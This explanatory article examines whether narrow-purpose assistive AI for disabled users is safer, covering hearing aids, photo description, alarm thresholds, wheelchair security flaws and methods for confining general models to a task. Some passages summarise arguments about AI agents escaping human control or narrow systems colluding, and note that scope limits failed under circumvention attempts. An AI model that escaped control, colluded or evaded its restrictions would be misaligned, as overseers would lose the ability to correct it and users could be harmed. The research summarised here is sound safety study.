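# Safety and benefits of narrow-purpose assistive AI for disabled users

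## What narrow-purpose assistive AI is

Narrow-purpose assistive AI is software that does one limited job for a disabled person, such as captioning speech, describing a photograph or prompting the next step of a task. It is a type of assistive technology, which United States law defines as technology intended to "increase, maintain, or improve the functional capabilities of people with disabilities" (quoted in Hanuschock and Silverman, *Innovation for Access*, 2026, a report from the American Foundation for the Blind). Assistive technology also includes wheelchairs, hearing aids and phone apps that support communication or memory.

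The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Improving access to Assistive Technology*, estimates that 2.5 billion people need at least one assistive product and expects the number to pass 3.5 billion by 2050. The estimate dates from 2022, when WHO and UNICEF reported in *Almost one billion children and adults with disabilities and older persons* that nearly a billion of these people go without. In some poorer countries, as few as 3% of those in need have access. These figures cover all assistive products, so they measure the need that AI tools might help meet, not demand for AI.

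Value alignment means making an AI system act in line with the values and intentions of the people it serves or affects. A tool with one job should avoid much of the difficulty of doing this, since it has few possible goals and actions. How much it avoids depends on what is narrow about it, and products sold for a single job differ a good deal in their underlying design.

### Three kinds of system

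Safety researchers usually divide AI into general-purpose and narrow systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that more than 100 people from 13 countries discussed, covers general-purpose systems, which can perform a wide range of tasks or be adapted to do so. It leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Many assistive tools fit neither category well because they are general models behind a narrow interface. "Narrow-purpose tool" here means any tool offered for one bounded job, whatever model it runs on.

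A single-function model is trained for one task and cannot do others. The noise filter in Phonak's Audéo Sphere hearing aids is an example. The microphone picks up a voice and the surrounding noise as a single signal. The hearing aid cuts this signal into short slices of time and splits each slice into 64 frequency bands. In each band, the signal is X = S + N, where S is the speech and N the noise. If S were known, multiplying X by the ratio M = S/X (the "mask") would recover the speech exactly. Since only X is available, a neural network estimates M from it, with values near zero where noise dominates, and the hearing aid multiplies X by the estimate. Folkeard, Ashkanichenarlogh and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Phonak's parent company Sonova, explain in *The Effect of Deep Neural Network Implementation on Speech Recognition, Listening Effort* that the network runs on its own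 processor and passes the cleaned sound to the ordinary hearing-aid circuitry. The network has 4.5 million parameters and was trained on 22 million sound samples, according to *Electromyographic responses of the auriculomotor system during effortful listening*. It can only produce masks, so it cannot caption a conversation.

Be My AI describes photographs for blind and low-vision people. It is a restricted general model, meaning a general-purpose model confined to one job by instructions, further training, filters or the app around it. Be My Eyes, the company that offers it, says in *Be My AI Image to text assistance* that it runs on OpenAI's GPT model. The user takes a picture, the app sends it to OpenAI, and a screen reader or the app's own voice reads the resulting description aloud. According to the company's *Using Be My AI*, the user can then type follow-up questions, send more pictures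 or call a sighted volunteer. Ingber reports in *Be My Eyes Comes to the Mac* that the company's AI descriptions became available on the Mac in July 2026.

General assistants are offered for any request. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses, for example, have a camera, microphones and speakers and connect the wearer to Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists them among a dozen such products and counts accessibility as one field of use alongside healthcare, tourism and industrial work. A blind wearer can ask the glasses the same question they would ask Be My AI, but the glasses have no declared purpose that would rule out other questions.

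### Task, actions and abilities

"Narrow" can describe the task a maker offers a system for, the actions the system can take, or the abilities of the model inside it. The hearing-aid filter is narrow in all three ways. Be My AI has a narrow task and can take very few actions, since it only returns words and the user does any physical task, such as opening a can or crossing a room. But the model that produces the words has the abilities of a general chatbot.

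Those abilities can change while the product keeps the same name and purpose. Be My AI ran on GPT-4 when Be My Eyes announced it in *Announcing ‘Be My AI,’ Soon Available for Hundreds of Thousands* (2023). In May 2024 it moved to GPT-4o, which the American Foundation for the Blind calls a much more advanced model. Anyone who tested the app in 2023 tested a different system from the one users had a year later.

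The task is also broader than the label "narrow-purpose" implies. Be My Eyes tells users that they can ask "any kind of question" about a picture, and a picture can show a contract, a rash or an exam paper. Makers try to keep such tools to their purpose through scope restriction, which means limiting what a system can take in, say or do. Some of Be My AI's limits are built into the service. It describes faces but cannot identify people, and in Illinois it does not describe faces at all because the company is cautious about a biometric privacy law there. Be My Eyes also instructs users not to scan medicine bottles or read dosages with the tool, and not to give it sensitive personal or financial information, but does not mention any block in the app. A photograph of a pill bottle is therefore an out-of-scope request, meaning one that falls outside the tool's purpose and that the tool should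 decline, but the published rule relies on users not to make the request.

The actions a system can take vary independently of the other two dimensions. *Supporting Disabilities Using Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2025), a review in the journal *Disabilities*, describes a proposed exoskeleton for people recovering from paralysis, whose software maps the surroundings and guides the wearer's movement. It would have one job and a specialised model, but an error could move the wearer's body incorrectly. A general chatbot that only answers in text has wide abilities but hardly any power to act. Smart glasses are becoming broader in all three respects. Yuan and colleagues describe systems that infer what the wearer may need and respond through outside tools and connected services.

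### The tools by need

The table sets out common tools by the need they serve. Some of them, reminder apps especially, often work without any AI.

| Need | Typical tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Photo description, text reading | A photograph or printed page | Spoken, written or Braille text | The user |
| Seeing | Navigation aid | Camera images, distance readings, GPS position | Spoken directions and warnings | The user |
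| Hearing | Automatic captions | Speech | Text on a screen | The user |
| Hearing | Noise filter | Speech mixed with noise | Clearer sound | The hearing aid, at once |
| Speaking | Word prediction, synthetic voice | Typed letters or chosen symbols | Suggested words, then speech | The user chooses, a listener responds |
| Remembering and planning | Planners, reminder apps | Tasks and times | Prompts | The user |
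| Social communication | Practice apps, emotion recognition | Answers, faces or drawings | Feedback or a named emotion | The user, a caregiver or a therapist |

Hearing aids are unusual because they act on their own output. Phonak reports that the software controlling its hearing aids scans the wearer's surroundings 700 times a second and adjusts the settings in real time. The wearer does not request or approve these changes, whereas someone using a photo description has time to doubt it before acting on it.

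Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the methods and devices that supplement or replace speech, from symbol boards to devices that talk. Hanuschock and Silverman describe two main uses of AI in AAC: generating synthetic voices and predicting what a user is typing. Prediction matters to people for whom typing each letter takes effort. Listeners take the output as the user's own words, so if the user doesn't catch a wrong prediction, listeners will attribute to them something they didn't mean to say.

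People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) use digital planners and task managers to organise their time and stay on task. Other apps teach autistic people about facial expressions and social cues. *Supporting Disabilities Using Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* also covers systems whose output goes mainly to someone other than the disabled person. One of them, PandaSays, classifies autistic children's drawings as showing joy, sadness or anger, reports the result to caregivers and therapists, and can have a small robot perform matching activities. Alignment seems less simple here, even though the task is very narrow, because the adult who relies on the label and the child it describes may want different things.

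In sign-language recognition, the deaf person signs to a camera and a hearing person who does not sign reads the resulting text. One prototype in the same review recognises 20 words of Arabic Sign Language, far too few for ordinary conversation.

### From prototype to product

The review in *Disabilities* covers 30 prototypes published between 2020 and 2024, with five selected for each of six conditions (Down syndrome, autism, mobility impairment, hearing impairment, ADHD and visual impairment). One of its research questions was which disabilities attract the most research, but it cannot answer this because the equal shares it reports result from that selection.

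The prototypes' descriptions show more clearly whom they serve. All ten systems for hearing and visual impairment help a disabled person do something, such as find a route, notice a siren or learn to read. Four of the five systems for ADHD diagnose or detect the condition, as do three of the five for Down syndrome, two of them before birth. A program that detects signs of Down syndrome in a fetal ultrasound may have medical uses, but it doesn't improve anything a disabled person can do, so it isn't assistive technology under the legal definition. Diagnosis and detection make up 63% of the sample, although that category also includes object detection for blind users. Headline counts of "AI for disability" can therefore include much work that doesn't give disabled people a tool.

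Few of the prototypes have been used outside controlled settings. Ninety per cent were designed for indoor use, and few are judged to be "validated at scale", though no number is given. Ten visually impaired people used one of the better-tested prototypes, a Chinese image-description app, for seven days.

The count is firmer for hearing devices. *Hearing Smarter* (Hanegan, Andos and colleagues, 2026) found 46 peer-reviewed studies of AI models for hearing aids published from 2010 to 2025. In 38 of them the model ran on a personal computer or another offline platform, and in only two did it run inside the hearing aid. Twenty studies used no human listeners, and only one tested its model with hearing-impaired people in real-world conditions. Speed is part of the reason, since a hearing aid has about 5 to 10 milliseconds to process sound before wearers notice an echo or a change in their own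 voice, and only ten of the models were clearly fast enough. The count suggests that much of the published research describes devices that nobody wears, though manufacturers may know more about their own products than they publish.

### Verifiability

Every tool in the table makes mistakes. General models also hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent output that the input does not support, such as a caption for words nobody spoke. How much harm a mistake does depends partly on the output's verifiability, meaning how easily the user can check it without the tool. Checking is often harder for disabled users. A blind person who doubts a photo description can't look at the photo as a sighted person would. Hanuschock and Silverman make this point about blind and low-vision users and also about deaf and hard-of-hearing users, who are less able to check a caption by listening.

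One survey participant photographed a tube of ointment, asked for the directions, and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The participant caught the error because ointment does not come in tablets. If the answer had been to apply it four times a day instead of the correct two, it would have sounded plausible. Users who can't see or hear the original can only check whether an answer is plausible, which catches absurd errors much better than likely ones. Another participant's captions showed a plausible but wrong date for a citizenship ceremony.

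How easily users can check a tool's output depends on the tool and the person. Someone who uses word prediction can normally read a suggestion before speaking it, unless they have difficulty reading. A hard-of-hearing person may check captions against lip movements and what they can still hear, but a person who is fully deaf and does not lip-read cannot. A person who needs a memory aid would struggle to notice that a reminder never came. People who use a tool to interpret facial expressions because they find them hard to read have a similar problem, since they would need that skill to dispute the tool's answer.

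A narrow task does not by itself make a system's output easier to check. *Revolutionary Speech Understanding with Spheric Speech Clarity*, a Phonak paper (Hasemann and Krylova, 2024), says that the filter distinguishes "wanted and unwanted sound" and removes the latter. If it removed a voice the wearer wanted to hear, the wearer would hear nothing in its place. The filter is the narrowest system described here, and this kind of error is among the hardest for a user to detect.

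Some checks come with the products. Be My Eyes suggests asking Be My AI whether a picture is out of focus. This helps users aim the camera, but it doesn't independently test the description because the answer comes from the same model. Calling a volunteer does provide an independent check, as does taking financial papers to a trusted friend or relative, which the company advises. However, the user then has to show someone else the bank statement, and being able to read it alone is one reason for wanting such a tool.

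## Why a narrow scope should make a tool safer, and where the argument fails

The safety case for narrow tools rests on a contrast with open-ended systems. A household robot that accepts any instruction will meet situations its designers never considered, and its software will have to work out what to aim for in them. Captioning software has no such decisions to make. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

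1. An open-ended system must choose among goals in situations that nobody foresaw, and designers cannot guarantee that it will choose well.
2. A tool with fixed inputs, outputs and actions leaves those choices to its user.
3. The failures that remain are errors within one task, and makers can test for them before release.
4. A narrow tool therefore avoids the hardest part of value alignment.

Robots that keep learning after release show the difficulty with open-ended systems most clearly. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Acceptable Misalignment* that designers do not know what these robots will learn, where people will use them or what they will use them for. One response is to give the robot human values, so that it behaves acceptably even in situations nobody predicted. Van Lier and colleagues think this can never fully succeed, because somebody has to pick the values,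 the values may conflict, people change their minds about them, and engineers may fail to encode them with all their exceptions. An automated system such as a driverless underground train avoids these problems because it follows fixed rules and has no goals of its own.

Most assistive AI falls somewhere between the robot and the train. A captioning model learned its behaviour from data rather than following written rules, but it doesn't set itself new goals. A single purpose is not quite enough to make a system predictable, because if a robot keeps learning, its intended purpose limits where it works but not what it learns. The argument for narrow tools therefore holds only if the tool's behaviour stays fixed as well as its task.

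### Drexler, Bengio and Aguirre on limited systems

Drexler (2019) gives an early and detailed version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposes that people could get everything they want from advanced AI through a collection of services, each doing a bounded task, without building a single all-purpose agent. His main example is translation, a task that ends once the system has produced the translated text. A system might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but training it for quality and efficiency would direct that knowledge towards translating. It would have no reason to protect itself or acquire resources, because those are useful only to a system with goals that extend into the future.

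Captioning and photo description fit this pattern closely. Drexler's version also covers restricted general models such as Be My AI, because he wants to limit the task, not the system's knowledge. It is therefore more useful for current assistive products than a version that requires a small, specialised model.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by three properties that come in degrees: its intelligence, its goal-directedness and its "affordances", meaning the actions open to it. The paper claims that an AI system needs all three to escape human control in a dangerous way, and that removing any one would therefore deal with most such risks. Engineers can narrow a system's intelligence by training it on limited data for one task, or by distilling a small model from a general one. They can also restrict its actions to its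 own field, such as driving a car.

Bengio and colleagues say only that a narrow agent "might be operated safely" if its capabilities are limited enough. They do not think narrowness removes all the risks of agency, and several narrow systems could also collude. As extra protection, they suggest a separate AI without goals, which would estimate the risk of harm from a proposed action and block the action if that risk was too high.

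In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre similarly argues that AI becomes uncontrollable when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to prevent that combination and companies to build "Tool AI" instead, which can be very capable as long as it lacks at least one of the three. A hearing aid's noise filter is autonomous, since it acts without asking, but it has almost no generality. Be My AI runs on a general model but waits for a question and then only answers it. Both would count as tools, but only the filter would fit Aguirre's definition of narrow AI, which is a system deliberately trained for one task or a few.

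All three versions mainly address loss of control, in which a system pursues its own ends and resists correction. If the arguments are right, a captioning app will not do this, but few people feared that it would. The arguments apply much less to ordinary mistakes. A photo-description tool has little autonomy, no long-term goals, and a task that ends with each answer, but it can still hurt someone by misreading a medicine label. Aguirre acknowledges that tools carry risks, which he says society can govern like those of other powerful technologies. For restricted general models, even the protection against loss of control depends on whether the restrictions hold.

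### The choices left inside a narrow task

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a tool leaves the choices to its user. In an unpublished philosophy draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2022) argues that value alignment is a problem for narrow systems too. He compares it to what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for them. For example, a car owner relies on a mechanic who knows more about the car and may want to sell unnecessary repairs. An AI system's objective function, the score that training pushes it to improve, corresponds to the mechanic's aims. This score is only a stand-in for what people want, and the two can differ even when the task is small.

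An obstacle warner for blind pedestrians shows how. Suppose that for each object ahead its software estimates p, the probability that the object is a hazard. If the device warns and there is no hazard, the false alarm has a cost, Cf. If it stays silent and there is a hazard, the miss has a cost, Cm. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) uses this scheme for vehicles. On average, a warning costs (1 − p) × Cf and silence costs p × Cm. Warning is the better choice when

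(1 − p) × Cf < p × Cm,

which rearranges to

p > Cf / (Cf + Cm).

This assumes that a correct warning has zero cost and always prevents the accident. The right-hand side is the threshold at which the device should start to warn, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

| Cost of a false alarm (Cf) | Cost of a miss (Cm) | Warn when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
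| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% |

Suppose 100 objects each have a 5% chance of being a hazard. A device with the 1% threshold warns about all of them and gives about 95 false alarms. A device with the 9% threshold gives no warnings and misses about five hazards. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, five misses are as bad as 500 false alarms, so it is better to warn. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, five misses are as bad as 50 false alarms, so it is better not to warn. The two devices can have identical sensors and make equally accurate estimates. They behave differently because someone made a different judgment for each about how bad it is to interrupt a blind person with a false alarm.

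Even Bengio and colleagues, who see narrowness as a protection, accept that weighting one class more heavily amounts to a value. They say a classifier trained simply to predict accurately has no goals, but one that gives a class double weight "does have a preference". In the table, doubling the weight of a miss moves the threshold from 50% to 33%.

Blind people disagree about which alerts are worth the interruption. *We are at the mercy of others' opinion* (2024), a study of how technology could help blind people browse in shops, asked participants which obstacles they wanted to hear about. Two white-cane users wanted alerts when walking around pedestrians, but three other participants, two of them guide-dog owners, did not. A guide dog already steers its owner around people, so for the guide-dog owners an alert adds little and interrupts them.

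*StreetNav* (2023), which describes a system that uses street cameras to guide blind pedestrians, found a similar split. Participants rated their ability to avoid obstacles with the system at 4.38 out of 5 on average, and it made them more aware of obstacles than an existing navigation app did. But those who were confident with their cane or dog considered the obstacle information unnecessary. Some people also valued the information because they liked to know what was around them even when it wasn't in their way, a benefit the cost formula leaves out.

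The harm an error does also depends on the situation. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) reviews earlier research reporting that some navigation errors are manageable in a familiar place but become a problem when they lead to an embarrassing encounter with a bystander. A single threshold set at the factory will be wrong for many users, and wrong some of the time for any one user.

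A maker could answer that this is a very small alignment problem, because the device has only one number to get right and a slider would let each user set it. That answer is good but incomplete, and a comparable slider for a household robot is hard to imagine. Better sensors would also help, because the threshold matters only for uncertain cases. If every estimate were close to 0% or 100%, all the thresholds in the table would produce the same warnings.

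But a slider does not show the user what they are choosing. When the device is silent, the user cannot tell whether the path is clear or the software estimated an 8% chance of a hazard and gave no warning. LaCroix thinks this sort of information gap causes alignment problems more than any conflict of aims does. He points out that even an agent who wants exactly what the principal wants can act wrongly if neither can tell the other what they know. A device that adjusted its threshold to the street, the crowd and the user's habits might serve its user better, but it would need much more information about the user's surroundings and would be less narrow.

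A captioning tool has to either print a swear word or mask it. *An Exploration of Captioning Practices and Challenges of Individual Content Creators* (2022) found that some YouTube creators caption their own swearing as "[Swear Word]" so that the platform does not cut their advertising income, although hearing viewers still hear the word. These creators wrote or edited the captions themselves, but an automatic tool needs a rule for the same case, and whoever writes it may be thinking of advertisers, children or the company's reputation. The study's deaf and hard-of-hearing participants complained about a related practice, replacing a joke with "[Joke]", because they felt it treated them unequally.

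Standard accuracy tests barely reflect the difference. Word error rate is the number of words a system substitutes, deletes or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Replacing a swear word with one placeholder in a ten-word sentence gives a word error rate of 10%, the same as mishearing "the" as "a". Because the measure weights all words equally, a tool could score very well while consistently hiding what deaf viewers most want to know about how someone spoke.

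A narrow tool can also have the wrong objective. Drexler lists seductive and addictive applications among the risks of AI services. An app for practising conversation could stay within its purpose while its maker trains it to keep people practising as long as possible, whether or not they get better at talking to others.

LaCroix's position is partly a matter of definition, because he counts nearly any problem that arises within a model, including bias and opacity, as a value-alignment problem. It would be surprising if narrow systems had no such problems. He agrees with the defenders of narrow tools that the problem of control arises only for much stronger systems. The remaining disagreement is substantive, as the obstacle warner shows. Makers of narrow tools make value choices on behalf of disabled people, usually without announcing them, but these choices are few enough that a maker could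 list and publish them.

Van Lier and colleagues offer a way to judge such choices without requiring perfect alignment. They compare the problem to building a playground, where some child will eventually fall and the builder must make sure that nobody falls far or onto concrete. They call misalignment acceptable when the remaining risk of harm is limited and justified, and people can revise their assessment of it. They developed this standard for robots that learn, but it also suits the obstacle warner well. A fixed, unpublished threshold would do badly on the last condition, even if the maker had chosen it carefully.

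### What testing can find

The clearest advantage of narrow tools is that they are easier to test. Drexler argues that stable products built for a specific purpose are well suited to extensive testing before release. A tester can list what an obstacle-warning tool ought to detect, but not everything a general assistant might be asked.

If a hazard-warning tool detects all n hazards in a trial, its maker can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3/n of such hazards, or about 1% after 300 detections. This limit applies only to hazards like the ones in the trial. For example, a trial in a building without glass walls doesn't show how often the tool would miss them.

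*MR.NAVI* (2025) describes an indoor navigation aid whose faults illustrate this. It marks obstacles with virtual cubes and leads the user with sound from a virtual ball that moves along the free path. Users rated how well the cubes were placed at 3.71 out of 5. The system detected most obstacles but missed glass walls and stairs, which are among the most dangerous for a blind person. The ball always pointed to free space 1.5 metres ahead, so it could lead someone towards an obstacle more than 2 metres away and then change position abruptly.

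These results partly support the case for narrow tools, since an ordinary user test found the faults and the remedies are fairly clear. The developers suggest algorithms that plan a whole route, and sounds that warn only of nearby obstacles. But users said they had difficulty finding the path by sound "when their eyes were closed", which suggests that at least some of them were sighted. Sighted people may handle sound cues quite differently from people who have used a cane for years, so the users' rating of 3 out of 5 for the audio is weak evidence of how blind people would manage.

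The ball's fault also shows that limits meant to prevent one danger can create another. Bengio and colleagues recommend letting an AI system plan only a short way ahead, so that it cannot form complex and dangerous plans. For a navigation aid, a short planning distance caused the danger, because 1.5 metres gives someone walking at an ordinary pace little more than a second's warning.

Drexler's claim also depends on the word "stable". Be My AI moved from one OpenAI model to another within a year of its release while its name and purpose stayed the same. A maker that tests a restricted general model has to repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changes, and the model's supplier may decide when that happens.

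### Physical danger and security

A tool with a narrow task can still injure people. This is true of a smart wheelchair that only drives its user around obstacles, or a guide robot that only leads a blind person along a route. False alarms can also be more dangerous when a tool controls movement. A false alarm from an obstacle warner is an unnecessary noise, but a wheelchair that brakes by itself could mistake a shadow for a kerb and stop halfway across a road. Its maker therefore can't make it safe just by lowering the threshold until it brakes for everything.

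Moving devices also give attackers more ways to cause harm. *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) compares voice assistants with assistive robots, including intelligent wheelchairs and exoskeletons. An attacker might replay a recording of someone's voice to a voice assistant or intercept what it sends to the cloud, usually resulting in a loss of privacy or an unauthorised command to another device in the home. With a robot, an attacker could feed false data to its cameras or depth sensors, alter its picture of the surroundings, or insert commands between the software and the motors. Any of these could make the robot move dangerously close to its user. Elsayed reasons from how the systems are built and did not carry out any attacks, so her comparison shows what is possible but not how likely it is.

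On 30 December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned about two powered wheelchairs on sale from the Japanese company WHILL, the Model C2 and the Model F. According to CISA's *ICSMA-25-364-01* (2025), the chairs accepted Bluetooth connections without checking who was connecting, so someone within range could take control of them. GCVE's *CVE-2025-14346* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, adds that an attacker could move the chair, override its speed restrictions and change its settings without the user doing anything.

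SecurityWeek reports that the flaw received a critical severity rating. A team at the security company QED Secure Solutions found it, and WHILL has since "deployed fixes", according to *1 Advisory and 1 Update Published* (Coyle, 2025). The database entry recorded no known exploitation as of 5 January 2026.

The flaw had nothing to do with AI, and testing the chair's driving would not have revealed it. It matters to the scope argument because a tool with fixed actions leaves the choices to whoever controls its inputs, who may not be the user. Limits on actions can still reduce the harm, provided the commands they restrict cannot change them. An attacker who takes over a captioning app can show false text but cannot push anyone down a flight of stairs. The WHILL chairs had speed limits, but the attacker could switch them off through the same connection.

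### The case for broader assistants

Some researchers think that narrow tools are the wrong goal for disabled users. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, make the strongest case for this view. They write only about blind and visually impaired people. From 417 publications dated 2012 to 2025 they collected 778 examples of tasks that researchers have tried to help with. Reading and text account for 293 of these, moving around safely for 253, questions about a scene or object for 141, and recognising and operating everyday objects for 91. (By these counts reading makes up 38% and mobility 33%, though the paper's own chart gives 35% and 34%.)

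Hu and colleagues argue that existing aids tend to do one thing, such as detecting obstacles, and give little help with understanding the wider situation. Someone trying to reach a pharmacy and buy the right medicine has to find the building, avoid obstacles, locate the counter and read a label. Errors carry over from one stage to the next, so if a system is wrong about where the user is standing, its directions will also be wrong. They therefore want the field to move from single-function devices to assistive agents that combine perception, reasoning and action.

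They do not think that today's general agents are suitable. In their view four features of blind people's situation, which they call stressors, make these agents unsafe:

- **Limited verifiability.** If an agent describes a crossing as clear, a blind user has no immediate way to confirm it.
- **High-cost errors.** A wrong direction can cause an injury and a misread dose can cause illness, and the user can't safely find out by trial and error.
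- **Cognitive burden.** The user often has to listen to the agent while walking and paying attention to traffic, so a long answer can itself be a hazard.
- **Privacy exposure.** The camera records homes, medical papers and passers-by, and the agent may read private details aloud.

They say the developers of most agents assume that the user can see the same scene, check the output at a glance and correct mistakes easily. Larger models will not remove these assumptions, and greater autonomy and confidence can make matters worse for someone who cannot notice an error. They propose "accessibility alignment", which means fitting an agent's goals, behaviour and evaluation to the abilities and circumstances of blind users. An agent that takes someone to the right address by way of a dangerous crossing would fail by this standard.

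The proposed design process begins with a "Task Card" that states what the agent is for and which conditions are off limits. For outdoor navigation, the card forbids firm instructions to cross at an uncontrolled junction when the agent cannot reliably assess the critical signals. For medicine labels, a separate definition of success lists dosage, frequency, contraindications and interactions as critical fields. If the picture is blurred or two readings conflict, the agent must ask for another photograph or refer the user to a pharmacist. Developers now measure route length or the share of characters read correctly. Under this process, they would instead measure how often the agent gives unsafe instructions or invents a critical detail, and whether it declines to answer at the right times.

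A defender of narrow tools can accept nearly all of this and use it to support their own case. A declared task, a list of forbidden conditions and a rule for when to decline are all scope restrictions. Once Hu and colleagues have made their medicine reader safe, it has one job and a fixed output format, and it isn't allowed to guess. Their stressors also seem to count against broad tools at least as much as for them. An agent that follows the user all day records more of their private life than a label reader they open twice a week, and an agent that books taxis can make mistakes that a description tool can't.

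The 778 examples are weaker support for agents than they look. They show that blind people need help with many kinds of task, which could justify either one broad assistant or a dozen good tools. They also come from research papers, so they partly reflect what researchers like to build. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may underrepresent what blind people do outside research settings.

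The gaps between tools are harder for defenders of narrow scope to answer. Switching from a navigation app to a label reader to a photo describer takes effort, especially for a user who relies on audio and has a cane in one hand. Each tool may also give no information about anything outside its task. A label reader will not warn of the open cellar door behind the shelf, and a user who has come to rely on AI for warnings may take the lack of one to mean safety. Some users also experience a restricted tool's refusals as a loss of autonomy.

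Drexler's distinction between a system's knowledge and the actions it is allowed to take suggests a compromise. A developer could use a general model to interpret the whole scene, including the cellar door, but allow the tool only to speak and require it to decline to answer when the evidence is poor. This would address much of Hu and colleagues' complaint about situational awareness without letting the software act. It would not help with tasks that require action, such as filling in an inaccessible web form, and it would depend on the general model staying within its restrictions.

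Hu and colleagues have not tested their proposal on users. They describe it as a design framework and call for long-term trials. The most direct test of the dispute would compare blind people who use one broad assistant built to these rules with blind people who use several narrow tools for the same errands, and count the errors each group fails to notice.

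## Tests of whether scope limits hold

The scope argument applies to a restricted general model only while its restrictions hold. The model behind Be My AI can write poems and solve equations, and only its restrictions could stop it from doing so inside a photo-description app. A single-function model, such as a hearing aid's noise filter, needs no such restrictions because it has no other abilities.

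### How makers confine a general model

The simplest way to limit a model's scope is to write instructions. The maker writes a passage, called a system prompt, to describe the job and tell the model to decline everything else. The app places this passage before whatever the user types. The model's parameters stay the same, so it keeps all its other abilities.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. Engineers collect example requests, pair the on-task ones with good answers and the off-task ones with a fixed refusal, such as "I cannot answer that," and train the model to reproduce those responses. Preference training uses a better and a worse response to each request, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. The refusal is the better response to an off-task request and the worse response to an on-task one.

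Another method is to add a classifier that uses the model's internal states. As a language model processes a request, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers that represent the text. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, an early comparison of these methods from IBM. They averaged the numbers within each layer, joined the averages into one list, and trained a small network to classify requests as "accept" or "reject" from that list. The language model does not change, but the extra network adds some computing time to every request.

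Circuit breakers, which other researchers designed to block dangerous answers, disrupt the model's response to an off-task request. Let r be the numbers that the original model produces for a request at certain layers, and r′ the numbers that the retrained model produces. Training minimises

‖r − r′‖² for on-task requests, and

max(0, cos(r, r′)) for off-task requests.

The first expression is the squared distance between the two lists, so on-task requests still produce nearly the same numbers as before. The second uses the cosine, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the representation of an off-task request away from its original direction, and the model can no longer answer properly. It often repeats a word or fragment, which Yunis and colleagues counted as a rejection. A blind user would hear this as gibberish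 through a screen reader, so an app that used circuit breakers would need to detect the breakdown and give a plain message instead.

An app can limit how its model is used without relying on the model to decline requests. A captioning app with no text box gives users nowhere to type a question. An app can also check requests before passing them to the model, or accept only model answers in a fixed format. These limits weaken as a tool becomes more flexible. Be My AI, for example, takes any photograph and then typed follow-up questions, so almost any request can reach the model.

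### The IBM comparison

Yunis and colleagues ran most of their tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model with about 7 billion parameters. In one test they allowed it six kinds of task: judging the sentiment of a review, detecting toxic language, summarising, completing texts, writing stories and continuing dialogues. The off-task training examples came from only two areas, maths problems and working out what a described program would do. The researchers then tried new requests from those two areas and unfamiliar kinds of request, such as biology questions and recipes. They also kept the written instructions in place when they tested the trained methods and the classifier.

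| Method | Familiar off-task requests rejected | Unfamiliar off-task requests rejected | On-task requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 70% | 42% | 10% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| Preference training | 100% | 54% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| Circuit breakers | 100% | 79% | 10% |
| Classifier on internal states | 100% | 91% | 19% |

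Supervised fine-tuning did worse than instructions alone on unfamiliar requests, although it rejected nearly all the familiar ones. The model seems to have learned to recognise maths and programming rather than off-task requests in general. When Yunis and colleagues trained on a wider variety of off-task requests, fine-tuning became one of the best methods. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked well with as few as 128.

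The classifier was the strictest method, but it refused almost a fifth of the requests it should have accepted. Suppose a user makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are off task and of an unfamiliar kind. Compared with instructions alone, the classifier would stop about 25 more of those 50 but refuse about 85 more proper requests. That is a poor trade if most of the off-task answers would have been harmless. Compared with instructions alone, preference training would stop only about six more off-task requests but refuse about 85 fewer proper ones. The preference-trained model's on-task answers scored slightly lower than the untrained model's, at 0.21 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while fine-tuning raised the score to 0.46.

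These drawbacks depend heavily on the job. When Yunis and colleagues permitted only maths and programming, the classifier rejected 93% of unfamiliar requests and wrongly refused 4% of proper ones. Circuit breakers rejected 96% of unfamiliar requests but wrongly refused 16% of proper ones. Instructions alone rejected only 28% of unfamiliar requests. A maker would have to measure both kinds of error on its own tool, since neither test predicts them well.

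In an experiment closer to the problem an assistive tool faces, Yunis and colleagues tried to make a model summarise news but decline to summarise anything else. Every method except instructions did well if the training included other kinds of summary. Be My Eyes makes a similarly fine distinction when it lets users photograph soup tins but asks them not to photograph medicine bottles. The result suggests that a maker could train a model to follow such a rule if the training included medicine labels. But all these tests used text, and a blurred photograph of a bottle may be much harder to classify.

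None of the methods was close to perfect when the researchers tried to get around it. The classifier also performed poorly on smaller models, which matters for tools that run on a phone to avoid sending private photographs to a company's servers.

### Larger models and OffTopicEval

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well larger and newer models keep to written instructions in *OffTopicEval*. They gave 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 21 roles such as banking helper, trip planner and insurance guide. Each role had about a page of instructions listing allowed and forbidden behaviour, with examples and a standard refusal. The models were asked 50 in-scope questions for each role and 3,351 out-of-scope questions from a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from astronomy to law.

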